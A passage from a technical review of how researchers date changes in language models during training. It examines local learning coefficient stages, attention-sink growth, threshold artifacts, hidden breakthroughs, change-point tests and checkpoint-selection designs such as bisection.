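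Decoder norms were a less reliable measure of importance than indirect effects. Bayazit and colleagues removed important features one at a time and compared the effects between pairs of checkpoints. In Pythia, the ratio of effects had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with relative indirect effect and 0.787 with relative decoder norm. For one agreement task and the earliest pair of checkpoints, the correlations were 0.934 and 0.316. Relative indirect effect has an advantage because it is designed to approximate the result of removing a feature. The correlation of 0.316 is more informative because it shows that an early feature's norm can be a poor indicator of its use.

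The important features in Pythia changed from detecting particular word pieces to detecting broader groups, such as plural nouns for people. The researchers described the features without seeing their relative indirect effects, which makes this finding more convincing. New features also became important after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy had largely levelled off.

Choosing checkpoints around known shifts is a good way to study what differs before and after them. This choice can't show that features change unusually fast at those points, because Bayazit and colleagues selected the checkpoints partly for large changes in activity. Testing that would require a comparison with other triplets, equally far apart but chosen without looking at accuracy or activity. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions.

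Three checkpoints also show only roughly when a feature gains or loses importance. A feature that matters at 4 billion tokens but not at the other two checkpoints could have become important at any time between steps 512 and 2,000, and lost its importance at any time in the next 141,000 steps. Interpreting such features requires extra caution, because Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things.

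## Detecting phase transitions from checkpoints

Researchers use the term "phase transition" for at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Three meanings of "phase transition"

In the loosest sense, a phase transition is a period when a score, such as accuracy or the number of attention heads of some type, rises much faster than before or after. To show one, a study needs several checkpoints during the rise, a stated time scale, and a measure that does not itself create jumps.

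A phase transition can also be a change in the geometry of the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. Around one set of weights, many small adjustments may leave the loss unchanged, while around another almost any adjustment increases it. A study has to estimate this geometry at many checkpoints and then show, with separate measurements, that the model's structure or behaviour changed at the same times.

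In singular learning theory, a phase transition is a change in which solution Bayesian inference prefers as the amount of data grows. Each solution has a free energy, which is approximately

F = n × L + λ × ln n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss and λ is its complexity. Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lowest F.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 2.01 and a complexity of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 2.00 and a complexity of 30. With 10,000 examples, F is 20,192 for the simple solution and 20,276 for the complex one, so the simple solution is favored. With 40,000 examples, F is 80,506 and 80,318, so the complex solution is favored. The switch comes at about 19,800 examples and is sharp because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in F. The odds go from 100 to 1 for the simple solution to 100 to 1 for the complex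 one within about 1,000 examples.

To show a transition of this kind, a study has to identify both solutions, measure L and λ for each, and find that the switch happens where the formula predicts. This is difficult because ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and the formula uses the number of examples, not the number of training steps. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, therefore use the theory as an analogy, but they cite earlier work on small autoencoders (networks that compress and rebuild their input), which switched between ways of encoding data under both Bayesian inference and ordinary training.

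### What the local learning coefficient measures

The complexity λ in the formula is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. It measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a solution. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. Then

λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], in the limit of small ε

So each time the tolerance halves, the volume shrinks by a factor of 2 to the power λ.

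If a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, the area is proportional to the square root of ε. Halving ε leaves 71% of the area, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w₁² and doesn't depend on w₂, λ is also 1/2. Multiplying any of these losses by 100 makes it steeper but doesn't change λ, so the LLC doesn't measure steepness.

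Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a transformer. Hoogland and colleagues estimate the LLC at each checkpoint by sampling:

1. Start from the checkpoint's weights.
2. Take small steps that follow the gradient of the loss, with added random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint.
3. Average the loss over the weights visited, and subtract the checkpoint's own loss.
4. Multiply the difference by a constant.

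In symbols,

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

For the language model, each estimate used 20 random walks of 200 steps from the checkpoint, with nβ at about 21.7. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss during the walks, so a rise of 2 nats gives about 43.

The definition applies only at a local minimum of the loss, which a model in the middle of training has usually not reached. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the estimates were stable throughout training if the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough. Why the method works away from a minimum is an open question, so it seems safest to treat the curve as a repeatable index of the loss geometry and not as the λ of the formula.

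### From a curve to stage boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to two small transformers. The first, a language model with two layers and about 3 million weights, trained for 50,000 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps but used one per 100 steps for most of their analysis. The second, a regression model with about 50,000 weights, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It trained for 500,000 steps, with 100 checkpoints spaced evenly and another 90 spaced logarithmically.

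The method places stage boundaries at plateaus in the local learning coefficient (LLC) curve. It fits a smooth curve to the LLC estimates using a Gaussian process and calculates the curve's slope in log time. A boundary is a point where the slope is zero, or where its absolute value reaches a local minimum below a small tolerance.

They list the choices that can move the boundaries: the gaps between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether to use linear or log time. The time scale doesn't move a boundary at a peak or trough of the smoothed curve, because the slope in log time is t times the slope per step, so both are zero at the same steps. It can move a boundary where the curve levels off while still rising, because that boundary depends on the tolerance, and a fixed tolerance in log time allows a smaller slope per step later in training. For example, a limit of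 1 unit per unit of ln t allows a slope of 0.001 per step at step 1,000, but only 0.00002 per step at step 50,000.

The rule divided each training run into five stages. Hoogland and colleagues then looked for other changes in each one:

| Stage | Steps | Other changes in the same stage |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0 to 900 | Predictions come to match the statistics of word-piece pairs |
| Language 2 | 900 to 6,500 | The model starts to use token positions and learns common longer sequences |
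| Language 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop; the LLC falls |
| Language 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads develop, and later tokens in a text become easier to predict |
| Language 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | None found |
| Regression 1 | 0 to 1,000 | The model learns the best guess that ignores its input examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | It learns to use those examples |
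| Regression 3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in its final normalisation step shrink to zero |
| Regression 4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | It keeps getting worse on large inputs; the shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression 5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | None found |

Eight of the ten stages therefore have a matching change. The match is most convincing at step 900 of the language model, where the fit to pair statistics is best at about the same time as removing position information starts to hurt performance. Both measurements are independent of the LLC. The same changes happened at step 900 in a one-layer model, but there step 900 was the second boundary, and the researchers did not closely investigate why the LLC had started falling at step 400.

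The match is less impressive for the long stages. Regression stage 2 lasts 39,000 steps, and Hoogland and colleagues looked for a change in each stage. A model that is still learning will usually show some change in that time. Placing boundaries at random and counting how many stages still had a matching change would give a useful baseline.

All five training runs of the language model went through stages 1 to 4, although stage 5 split further in three of them. All five runs of the regression model went through the same five stages. In the regression model, measures based on the steepness of the loss missed three of the four boundaries between stages, so the result depends on using the LLC. Two of the four boundaries were also clearly visible in the ordinary loss curve.

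This is good evidence that the geometry of the loss changes along with the model's structure and behaviour, at least in small transformers. It is much weaker evidence for Bayesian phase transitions. In the standard account, a model moves to a solution with lower loss and higher λ, but the LLC fell in language stage 3 and in regression stages 3 and 4. Hoogland and colleagues say theory does not yet explain these falls.

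### A separate coefficient for each attention head

A single LLC for the whole model does not show where in the network a change happened. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC for single attention heads in the same kind of two-layer language model, using a random walk that changes only one head's weights. They could also calculate the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code, to see how much of a head's information concerned that text.

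The heads' curves started out similar and then separated. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape with a clustering algorithm, and the groups matched the types of head they had identified separately, such as induction heads and heads that memorise common sequences. Two induction heads had nearly identical values on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Disabling each head in turn supported this difference, since the predictions that worsened most without the head with the higher code value involved more punctuation and special characters.

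The types come from the heads' behaviour at the end of training, so this is a case of endpoint anchoring. The clustering shows that heads which end up alike develop alike, but not that each head kept the same function throughout. Some heads in the study changed function. At step 8,500, the future induction heads were still helping to predict simple memorised sequences. One first-layer head contributed to matching brackets at the end of training but handled different sequences at step 8,500.

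A head's curve can also change while its weights stay fixed, because the loss also depends on the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues say that nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, though they think the estimates probably rank the heads correctly. The curves are therefore better for comparing heads than for determining when a particular head took on a role.

### What the method escapes

Using the LLC doesn't require choosing a concept, labels, a probe or a layer in advance. An analyst can find a change without knowing what the model was learning, which removes the main way the finished model influences a probing study. The LLC also doesn't depend on a list of surviving components.

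The analyst still chooses the text used to compute the loss, the strength of the noise and of the pull, and the settings for the boundaries. These choices can reintroduce endpoint anchoring. Hoogland and colleagues searched for good sampling settings for the regression model at its final checkpoint. They then applied the right remedy by checking these settings at several earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can make the estimates diverge earlier in training.

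Small changes are also hard to detect from plateaus in the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as learning to use examples in the input, to show up as separate stages. Language stage 5 covers two thirds of the run, and the model may have kept forming new representations during it without producing a clear boundary. LLC estimates are noisiest late in training.

### A step or a ramp in attention sinks

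Most claims about phase transitions concern jumps in a score, and these jumps depend heavily on which checkpoints are measured. Xu, for example, describes the growth of attention sinks as a sharp phase transition in OLMo and a gradual ramp in Pythia and OLMoE. For these curves, a head counts as a sink if its attention to the first token is at least 30 times the baseline.

The table compares the rises behind these labels. The last three rows give the average speed, in percentage points of all heads.

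| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's description | gradual | sharp | gradual |
| Share of heads that are sinks | 10.9% to 46.1% | 7.4% to 70.3% | 3.5% to 42.2% |
| Tokens (billions) | 6.3 to 80 | 117 to 264 | 20 to 104 |
| Rise per billion tokens | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Rise per doubling of tokens | 9.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Rise per 1% of the training run | 1.4 | 13.0 | 23.6 |

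The three models gained sinks at almost the same average speed per billion tokens. OLMo gained them by far the fastest per doubling of tokens, and OLMoE gained them the fastest relative to the length of its run. Calling only OLMo's rise sharp therefore makes sense in log time, but not on the other two scales.

Two neighbouring checkpoints are not enough to distinguish a step from a ramp, even in log time. OLMo's share was 7.4% at the first checkpoint and 70.3% at the second, 147 billion tokens later. It could have climbed steadily between them, or it could have stayed at 7.4% until 200 billion tokens and then jumped to 70.3% within a billion. A measurement at 190 billion tokens would help. The share there would be about 39% if it climbed steadily in linear time, about 45% if it climbed steadily in log time, and either 7.4% or 70.3% if it changed in a single step. An intermediate value would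 rule out a single step, but not two smaller ones.

A pair of checkpoints does establish a minimum for the fastest rate of change between them, because the rate must at some point have been at least as high as the average. By this measure, Pythia's change looks less gradual. Xu's counts by layer include a Pythia checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, where 38 of the 128 heads (29.7%) were sinks. The share therefore rose by at least 1.3 points per billion tokens at some point between 6.3 and 21 billion tokens, three times the corresponding minimum for OLMo.

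In log time, the same checkpoint supports Xu's description of Pythia. The share rose by 10.8 points per doubling before it and 8.5 points per doubling after it, which is nearly a straight line. For OLMoE, Xu's milestones imply that the share was between 10% and 30% at 41 billion tokens. Up to 32 points of the rise could therefore have come in a single jump between 41 and 104 billion tokens, so the evidence for a gradual rise is weaker for OLMoE.

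Xu calls OLMo's jump "discontinuous" in one place but acknowledges in the limitations section that the true change could be sharper or smoother than it appears on the checkpoint grid. Most of OLMo's sinks appeared within about 1.2 doublings of training, faster in log time than anything measured in Pythia, but the data don't show a discontinuity. Xu also infers that OLMoE's use of subnetworks smooths the transition. With one run of each model and a possible 32-point step in OLMoE, this is only a hypothesis.

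### Thresholds that turn slopes into jumps

Even with better checkpoints, the sink count could mislead because it depends on a threshold. It includes a head with 31 times the baseline attention but not one with 29 times. If many heads are just below the threshold, a modest increase in all of them can look like a sudden transformation of the network.

For example, suppose the heads' attention ratios follow a bell curve on a log scale, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. If the median ratio doubles from 18 to 36, the share of heads above 30 rises from about 7% to about 70%. That would be enough to produce OLMo's whole rise, even if every head changed smoothly. Plotting the median ratio next to the count would show whether something like this happened.

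Scores that require several things to be right at once have the same effect. If an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently, the chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵:

| Accuracy on each token | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct answers | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |

The top row rises by 10 points each time, while the bottom row rises by 5 points at first and by 26 at the end. A jump that appears only in the stricter score depends as much on how the score is calculated as on the model, so it is poor evidence that the model's internal activity changed suddenly. The jump may still matter to users who need the whole answer to be right.

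### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth curve

Averaging can hide real jumps. If a model learned 100 skills suddenly, at 100 different times, the average loss would fall in 100 small steps and look smooth. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to recover such jumps by splitting the loss both by individual token and by direction of movement in weight space.

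1. At intervals during training, they find the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones.
2. For each token and direction, they estimate how much the weights' movement in that direction changed the loss on that token. This is mainly the slope of the loss along the direction multiplied by the distance moved, with a correction for curvature.
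3. They add up these changes over training, which gives every token a separate curve for each direction.
4. Within each direction, they group tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

The first test used a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, measured every 20 steps. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that needed a carry. Those cases made up at most 51% of any group, compared with 97% with the split by direction.

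That comparison somewhat favours the new method, which groups tokens separately in each of up to 50 directions and so has many more groups to pick the best from. But one of the first two directions already had a group with 90% carries, so the larger number of groups is unlikely to explain the result.

The timing of the breakthroughs is less certain. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the step t that maximises

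[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the token's loss curve and Δ is 100 steps. They call it hidden if the average date in a group falls after step 1,000, when the overall loss has levelled off. By this rule, 35.5% of their groups had hidden breakthroughs, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

Every curve has a maximum, so the rule gives a date even to a curve of pure noise. In a run of 10,000 steps, most such dates would fall after step 1,000 and count as hidden. The date also depends on the formula's sign. For a falling loss, the formula as printed is largest where the drop levels off, but with the opposite sign it would be largest where the drop begins. Setting a minimum size for the change, and testing it against curves with their step-to-step changes shuffled, would make the 35.5% easier to interpret.

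The method also selects on the endpoint. Kangaslahti and colleagues discard directions along which the average loss rose between the first and last checkpoints. For each remaining direction, they then discard tokens whose own loss rose along it. This second step removes an average of 47% of tokens per direction in the addition task and 53% in a second experiment on English text. A skill that the model gained and then lost could disappear from the analysis.

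The rule would also remove about half of the tokens if their curves wandered at random. The remaining curves would then fall on average, purely because of the selection. But their average would fall steadily, so selection alone would not produce a sharp drop shared by many tokens.

The English experiment used a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One such group involved predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The examples make it plausible that smooth loss curves hide many faster changes. However, the method needs very frequent checkpoints, and the researchers expect a weaker signal in large models with fewer checkpoints.

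### Consistent phases without jumps

Training can also have distinct phases without any sudden change between them. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 combinations of model, random seed and checkpoint. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included transformers and two designs without standard attention, Mamba and RWKV.

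At each checkpoint, they used three quantities to predict the probability the model gave each word: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. The weights on these quantities changed in the same order in every model.

- In phase 1, the weight on word frequency rises sharply from about zero, and so does the weight on similarity.
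- In phase 2, the weight on frequency falls while the weight on five-word sequences rises.
- In phase 3, the changes slow down and the weights begin to settle.

The three quantities explained at least half of the variation in the models' word probabilities at all but the earliest checkpoints, and up to 98% when the weight on frequency peaked. The order agrees with the first two stages of Hoogland and colleagues' language model, which learned pairs of tokens before longer sequences.

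The boundary between phases 1 and 2 is a peak, which doesn't require a sudden jump and falls at the same checkpoint whether time is plotted on a linear or log scale. The start of phase 3 is less clearly defined, because whether a change has slowed depends on which scale is used.

The timing of the phases varied much more than their order. Larger Pythia models entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models entered them later. Counting tokens instead of steps did not bring the timings closer. The models trained on a different dataset, OpenWebText, processed about a quarter as many tokens per step as Pythia but still generally reached the phases in fewer steps.

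This is strong evidence for a common order because it covers many seeds and three designs, although the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens. It is weaker evidence that models switch from one strategy to another, because the three quantities are correlated, and a rising weight on longer sequences can account for some of what frequency explained before. Michaelov and colleagues also found that models still overestimated common words after the weight on frequency had fallen.

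### How long a transition may last

Some alignment researchers doubt that "phase transition" is the right term for these changes. They argue that each known example takes up a sizeable share of log training time, perhaps more than 5%. Supporters of the term reply that the changes take relatively few steps.

A change that spans 5% of log time can take up a small or large share of the training steps, depending on when it happens. In a run as long as Pythia's, 5% of log time is a 1.8-fold increase in the step count. A change of that length that starts at step 1,000 takes about 800 steps, or 0.6% of the run. One that ends at the final step takes 64,000 steps, or 45% of the run.

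The induction circuit in Hoogland and colleagues' language model formed between steps 6,500 and 17,000. That is 21% of the steps and 9% of log time counted from step 1, so its formation was not brief on either scale. Counting from step 100 would raise the share of log time to 15%, and training for longer would lower it.

Hoogland and colleagues respond that a stage doesn't have to be short. They expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief plateaus between them. This is a reasonable defence of stages in the loss geometry, but it means dropping the idea that a transition is necessarily rapid. Anyone hoping to catch a dangerous capability as it forms would get more warning from a slow change, but would have no single moment to look for.

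S-shaped curves also have a simpler explanation that doesn't require singular learning theory. Many abilities depend on several components, and improving one does little while the others are weak. If performance is the product of two components' strengths, raising one by 0.1 adds 0.01 to performance when the other is at 0.1, but 0.08 when the other is at 0.8. Performance therefore improves slowly at first and then faster, even if each component improves steadily.

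The language model's training history fits this explanation well. The model could not learn longer sequences until it used token positions, and induction heads depend on heads that attend to the previous token. The heads of the future induction circuit also began to work together in stage 2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs measurably changed. An S-shaped curve alone is not enough to tell which of the two explanations is right.

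### Change-point tests on correlated checkpoints

A statistical test might seem a more objective way to find a transition. Cui, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *ART*, offer a change-point test that makes few assumptions about the data. It gives each observation a score, ranks the scores from 1 to n, and calculates

T = n^(−3/2) × the largest value of |(R₁ − R̄) + … + (Rₜ − R̄)| over all t

where Rᵢ is the rank of observation i and R̄ is the average rank. The test then compares T with its values when the ranks are in random order. If nothing changed, every order is equally likely, so the false alarm rate is exact even for small samples.

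Researchers usually want to know whether a training curve jumps or rises steadily, but the test cannot distinguish the two. Suppose the scores at eight checkpoints rise steadily, so their ranks run from 1 to 8. The largest sum is 8, reached after four checkpoints. If the scores instead stay low for four checkpoints and then jump to a high level, the largest sum is also 8, however noise orders the scores within each level. Only 1 in 35 random orders gives a sum that large, so the test rejects "nothing changed" for both curves with the same p-value of about 2.9%.

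The guarantee of Cui and colleagues also requires independent observations. Each checkpoint develops from the one before, so a chance fluctuation can persist through several of them. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of ρ that decays at a constant rate, the variance of an average over many checkpoints increases by a factor of about

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, this factor is 9, so 90 checkpoints are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. A test that compares the averages before and after a fixed step but ignores the correlation would raise a false alarm about 51% of the time instead of 5%.

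Saving checkpoints ten times as often would not solve this, because the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints would rise to about 0.98 and the 900 checkpoints would still provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. More frequent checkpoints can show more precisely when a change happened, but they add little evidence that a small change is more than a fluctuation in that run.

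The measurement method can add further correlation. Hoogland and colleagues reuse the same random noise and the same batches of text for the LLC estimate at every checkpoint. This makes the curve smoother and real changes easier to see, but the smoothness doesn't indicate how large the error is. Separate training runs provide independent observations, so the repeated stages in their five runs are better evidence than a small p-value from a single curve would be.

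## Study designs that avoid hindsight and resolve timing

Researchers can avoid most errors in dating when a concept emerges in training, but they have to make some decisions in the right order. For instance, splitting the data after choosing a layer doesn't correct for the role of chance in that choice. The table lists the actions in order, starting with those that come before any measurement.

| Action | Distortion it removes | Cost |
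|---|---|---|
| State whether the study dates the final mechanism or the first representation of any kind | Reporting the date of one event as the date of the other | None |
| Fix the dating rule | Picking the rule that gives the expected result | A pilot run, or a guess at a suitable threshold |
| Use separate examples for fitting, selecting and measuring | Selection inflation | More labelled examples, or larger errors |
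| Score every layer at every checkpoint | Missing a concept that starts in another layer | More probes, but no extra runs of the model |
| Repeat the analysis with early, middle and final anchor checkpoints | A date that depends on one anchor | Two more analyses |
| Screen heads and features afresh at each checkpoint | Survivor selection | A full screen for every checkpoint |
| Make a coarse pass, then add checkpoints where the score changes | Late dates and false ties | A few extra checkpoints per event |
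| Repeat on other training runs and report intervals | Mistaking one run's history for a general one | New runs, unless public ones exist |

### Decisions before the first measurement

A study of how the final mechanism formed should choose its heads or layers on the final model, so it doesn't need the other anchors or the fresh screen. A study of when a model first represented a concept needs both. Writing the study's question down in one sentence makes it harder to drift to the other question once the results are in.

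The dating rule should specify the score, the threshold, the time scale, how long the score must stay above the threshold, and how to treat a concept that never reaches it. The choice of score alone can change the date substantially. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, small models learned tasks such as sorting and multiplication. The log-probability of the right answer crossed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy crossed 50%, and accuracy was usually between 0 and 15% at the earlier crossing. A researcher who chose between these scores after seeing the results could, for example, date the same skill to step 1,000 or step 10,000.

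That study counts a task as learned once accuracy stays at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. This guards against lucky scores, but its strictness depends on checkpoint spacing. The smaller models have a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000 and less often after that, so three consecutive checkpoints span 200 steps early on and roughly 1,700 steps later. Requiring the score to hold for a set number of steps would avoid this.

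A sensible threshold is hard to set without seeing any data, so researchers can choose the rule on a pilot run and apply it unchanged to other runs.

Researchers need to split the labelled examples into three parts, one to train the probes, one to pick the layer and settings, and one to supply the published scores. Yao and colleagues did something similar with circuits, using 400 sentence pairs to find the heads and neurons for verb agreement and 192 different pairs to measure their effect. Splitting reduces precision, since an 80% score has a standard error of 1.3 points with 1,000 examples for measurement and 1.8 points with 500. Rotating the parts through the three roles recovers most of the lost precision, because every example then counts once towards the published score.

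### Every layer and several anchors

A model computes the activations of all its layers whenever it processes a sentence, so scoring every layer takes more probes but no more runs of the model. For 2,000 sentences, storing one vector per layer of Pythia 1B takes about 130 megabytes per checkpoint at two bytes per number. Publishing the score for every layer at every checkpoint lets readers try another threshold or layer without repeating the study.

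To test the effect of the anchor, a researcher picks the layer, probe or heads separately at an early, a middle and the final checkpoint, then traces each choice through the whole run. If all three choices give the same date for when the representation emerges, the anchor hardly matters. If the dates differ, the representation moved or different components came to carry it during training, and the study should report all three dates.

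Probes allow a fuller version of this test, because a researcher can train one at each checkpoint and score it at all of them. For 37 checkpoints, this takes 37 probes and 1,369 scores per layer, and scoring takes little compute once the activations are saved. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* scores early probes on later checkpoints, using seven checkpoints of Apertus-8B. A probe from step 400,000 still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000, and the other early probes scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on later checkpoints. This suggests that a late anchor would do little harm after step 400,000, at least for these probes, which predict whether the model will answer correctly. The study doesn't cover the early period, when anchors matter most.

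*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) compares two anchors for selecting 36 attention heads whose attention can be replaced with a simpler, static pattern. Selections made a quarter of the way through training and at the midpoint shared 30 or 31 heads, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Their Jaccard overlap was over 0.7, about twice what Xu found between early and final induction circuits. The two results are compatible because the heads could have changed a good deal during the first quarter of training.

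Screening components afresh at each checkpoint, as Xu did, finds heads that later drop out. But a screen based on attention patterns can still be wrong about what a head does. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) gives an example of each kind of error:

- In OLMo 1B at step 1,000, a group of attention-sink heads gave the first token only 0.6 times the baseline attention. Disabling them still lowered accuracy far more than disabling matched heads did (by 6.1 standard deviations).
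- In Pythia 1B at step 512, heads that attend to the previous token gave it 74 times the baseline attention. Disabling them left accuracy unchanged and slightly improved the loss.

The researchers presumably identified the OLMo heads by anchoring to a later checkpoint, since a fresh screen at step 1,000 would have missed them. Disabling each head in turn at every checkpoint would also find such heads, but for Pythia 1B, which has 128 heads, this takes 128 extra passes through the test sentences per checkpoint.

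### Forward and joint selection

In a forward design, researchers make every choice using only early checkpoints, write down a prediction, and only then look at later checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues came close to this when they tried to pick out lasting features at step 1,000, although they needed later checkpoints to label the features.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) applies the idea across models. The study fits one constant to the step at which induction appears in five Pythia models, freezes it, and predicts the step for six models it has not yet measured. All six predictions fell within a preregistered margin of 25%, with a median error of 5%. A second version uses only a single attention score at step 512, before any of the models can do induction. Its six predictions also fell within the margin, with a median error of 12.8%.

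This is a good test because nobody could adjust the constant after seeing the answers. It is less demanding than six out of six suggests, because five of the six models are versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, so only Pythia 1B tests the formula at a new size. The result also covers only induction, and the next public Pythia checkpoints after step 512 are at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so any induction date in that range depends on interpolating across a gap wider than the 25% margin.

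Forecasts of other quantities have been less successful. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a run's final accuracy from statistics of its weights. The prediction worked when it used the whole run but was unreliable when it used fewer than about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) addresses the harder problem of forecasting emergence for individual runs. It gives an interval for each forecast and includes a blind, preregistered test.

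Joint selection uses all the checkpoints together, for example by picking the layer with the best average score across them. A crosscoder applies the same approach to features. No single checkpoint is the anchor, but the choice depends on which checkpoints are included.

The invented scores from the discussion of layer choice, with a threshold of 80%, show the difference. Layer 6 scored 60% at step 500, 82% at step 1,000, 80% at step 10,000 and 78% at step 143,000. Layer 12 scored 52, 64, 83 and 90% at the same steps.

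| Basis for choosing the layer | Layer | Emergence date |
|---|---|---|
| Score at step 143,000 (final anchor) | 12 | 10,000 |
| Score at step 1,000 (forward) | 6 | 1,000 |
| Mean over the four checkpoints (joint) | 6 | 1,000 |
| Mean after adding three late checkpoints with the final scores (joint) | 12 | 10,000 |

Adding three late checkpoints moves the joint date from step 1,000 to step 10,000, even though the early scores stay the same. Weighting checkpoints by length of training would reduce this problem, as it would with crosscoders.

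Forward selection avoids this because later checkpoints don't influence the choice. But it can't choose something that doesn't exist yet. A researcher who follows only layer 6 sees the score fall from 82 to 78% and may conclude that the concept is fading, even though it has become much clearer in layer 12. Early signals are also weak, so the choice can be close to random. If two layers truly differ by 1 point and each score has an error of 2 points, the better layer scores higher only 64% of the time.

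The best way to date first emergence is usually to make a fresh selection at each checkpoint and score it on separate examples. Forward selection is more useful for testing whether an early representation lasts, and joint selection is more useful for following many features under one set of labels.

### Where to put the checkpoints

A researcher who doesn't know when a concept will appear should start with a coarse set of checkpoints spaced evenly in log time. Wang and colleagues covered Pythia's whole training run this way with 19 checkpoints. The researcher should then add checkpoints wherever the score changes by more than its error, including where it falls.

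If a score crosses its threshold once and stays there, bisection is by far the cheapest way to refine the date. The researcher measures the middle of the gap, keeps the half that contains the crossing and repeats. The number of extra checkpoints is at most

log₂ (gap / desired resolution), rounded up

Xu sampled no OLMo 1B checkpoints between steps 56,000 and 126,000, and the share of heads that are attention sinks rose by 63 percentage points in that interval. If a checkpoint exists every 1,000 steps, bisection would find when the share crossed any given threshold to within 1,000 steps, using at most 7 extra checkpoints, while an even grid would need 69.

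Bisection could also help show whether the rise was a jump. Suppose the researcher always keeps the half with the larger change. After 7 measurements, the remaining gap would contain nearly all of the 63-point rise if it was a single jump, but only about 1 point if it was a steady ramp.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* uses bisection to find the first Pythia checkpoint that gets a task right, which requires testing at most 8 of the 154 checkpoints. The saving matters because the study covers ten runs at each of five model sizes. It is smaller for studies of many concepts and layers, because the search for each crossing visits different checkpoints. With a dozen concepts, it may be simpler to measure every checkpoint in the gap.

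A single wrong reading sends the search into the wrong half of the remaining checkpoints, and later readings can't correct the mistake. If each reading has a 5% chance of being on the wrong side of the threshold, seven readings have a 30% chance of containing at least one error. Measuring a few checkpoints on either side of the final answer can reveal such an error and takes little extra compute.

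### When bisection fails

Bisection can also miss an emergence completely if the score doesn't rise steadily. Suppose that, in the same 70,000-step gap, a concept is above the threshold from step 60,000 to step 75,000, drops below it, and returns for good at step 110,000. The search goes like this:

| Checkpoint measured | Result | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 91,000 | below | 91,000 to 126,000 |
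| 108,000 | below | 108,000 to 126,000 |
| 117,000 | above | 108,000 to 117,000 |
| 112,000 | above | 108,000 to 112,000 |
| 110,000 | above | 108,000 to 110,000 |
| 109,000 | below | 109,000 to 110,000 |

The search dates the concept to step 110,000, 50,000 steps late. The error can't be seen in the table. Bisection never goes back to the half it discarded, so its readings always fit a single crossing, whatever the real curve looks like. A few extra checkpoints placed at random over the whole gap can reveal a reversal.

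Real reversals happen. Dahiya and Blondin traced the attention head that suppresses the repeated name in sentences about Mary and John. In Pythia 410M, its attention to the second mention of the name was 0.06 at step 2,000, 0.72 at step 3,000 and 0.34 in the final model. Step 2,000 and the final model are both below a threshold of 0.5, so a bisection between them would have no crossing to look for, even though the head was strongly engaged at step 3,000.

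Yao and colleagues also found reversals in two of their ten runs of Pythia 410M. The number of neurons needed for half of the agreement effect generally shrank during training, but it rebounded sharply at step 83,000 in one run and at step 123,000 in the other. Both rebounds coincided with spikes in the training loss.

### Confirming a jump on fresh runs

Adding checkpoints around the largest visible jump is sensible, but it makes the jump look better established than it is. Suppose nothing changes during training, and a researcher measures 21 checkpoints with an error of 2 points each. The largest rise between neighbouring checkpoints will still average more than 5 points. A researcher who adds checkpoints only where the largest rise appears will therefore have the most detail in an interval chosen partly by chance.

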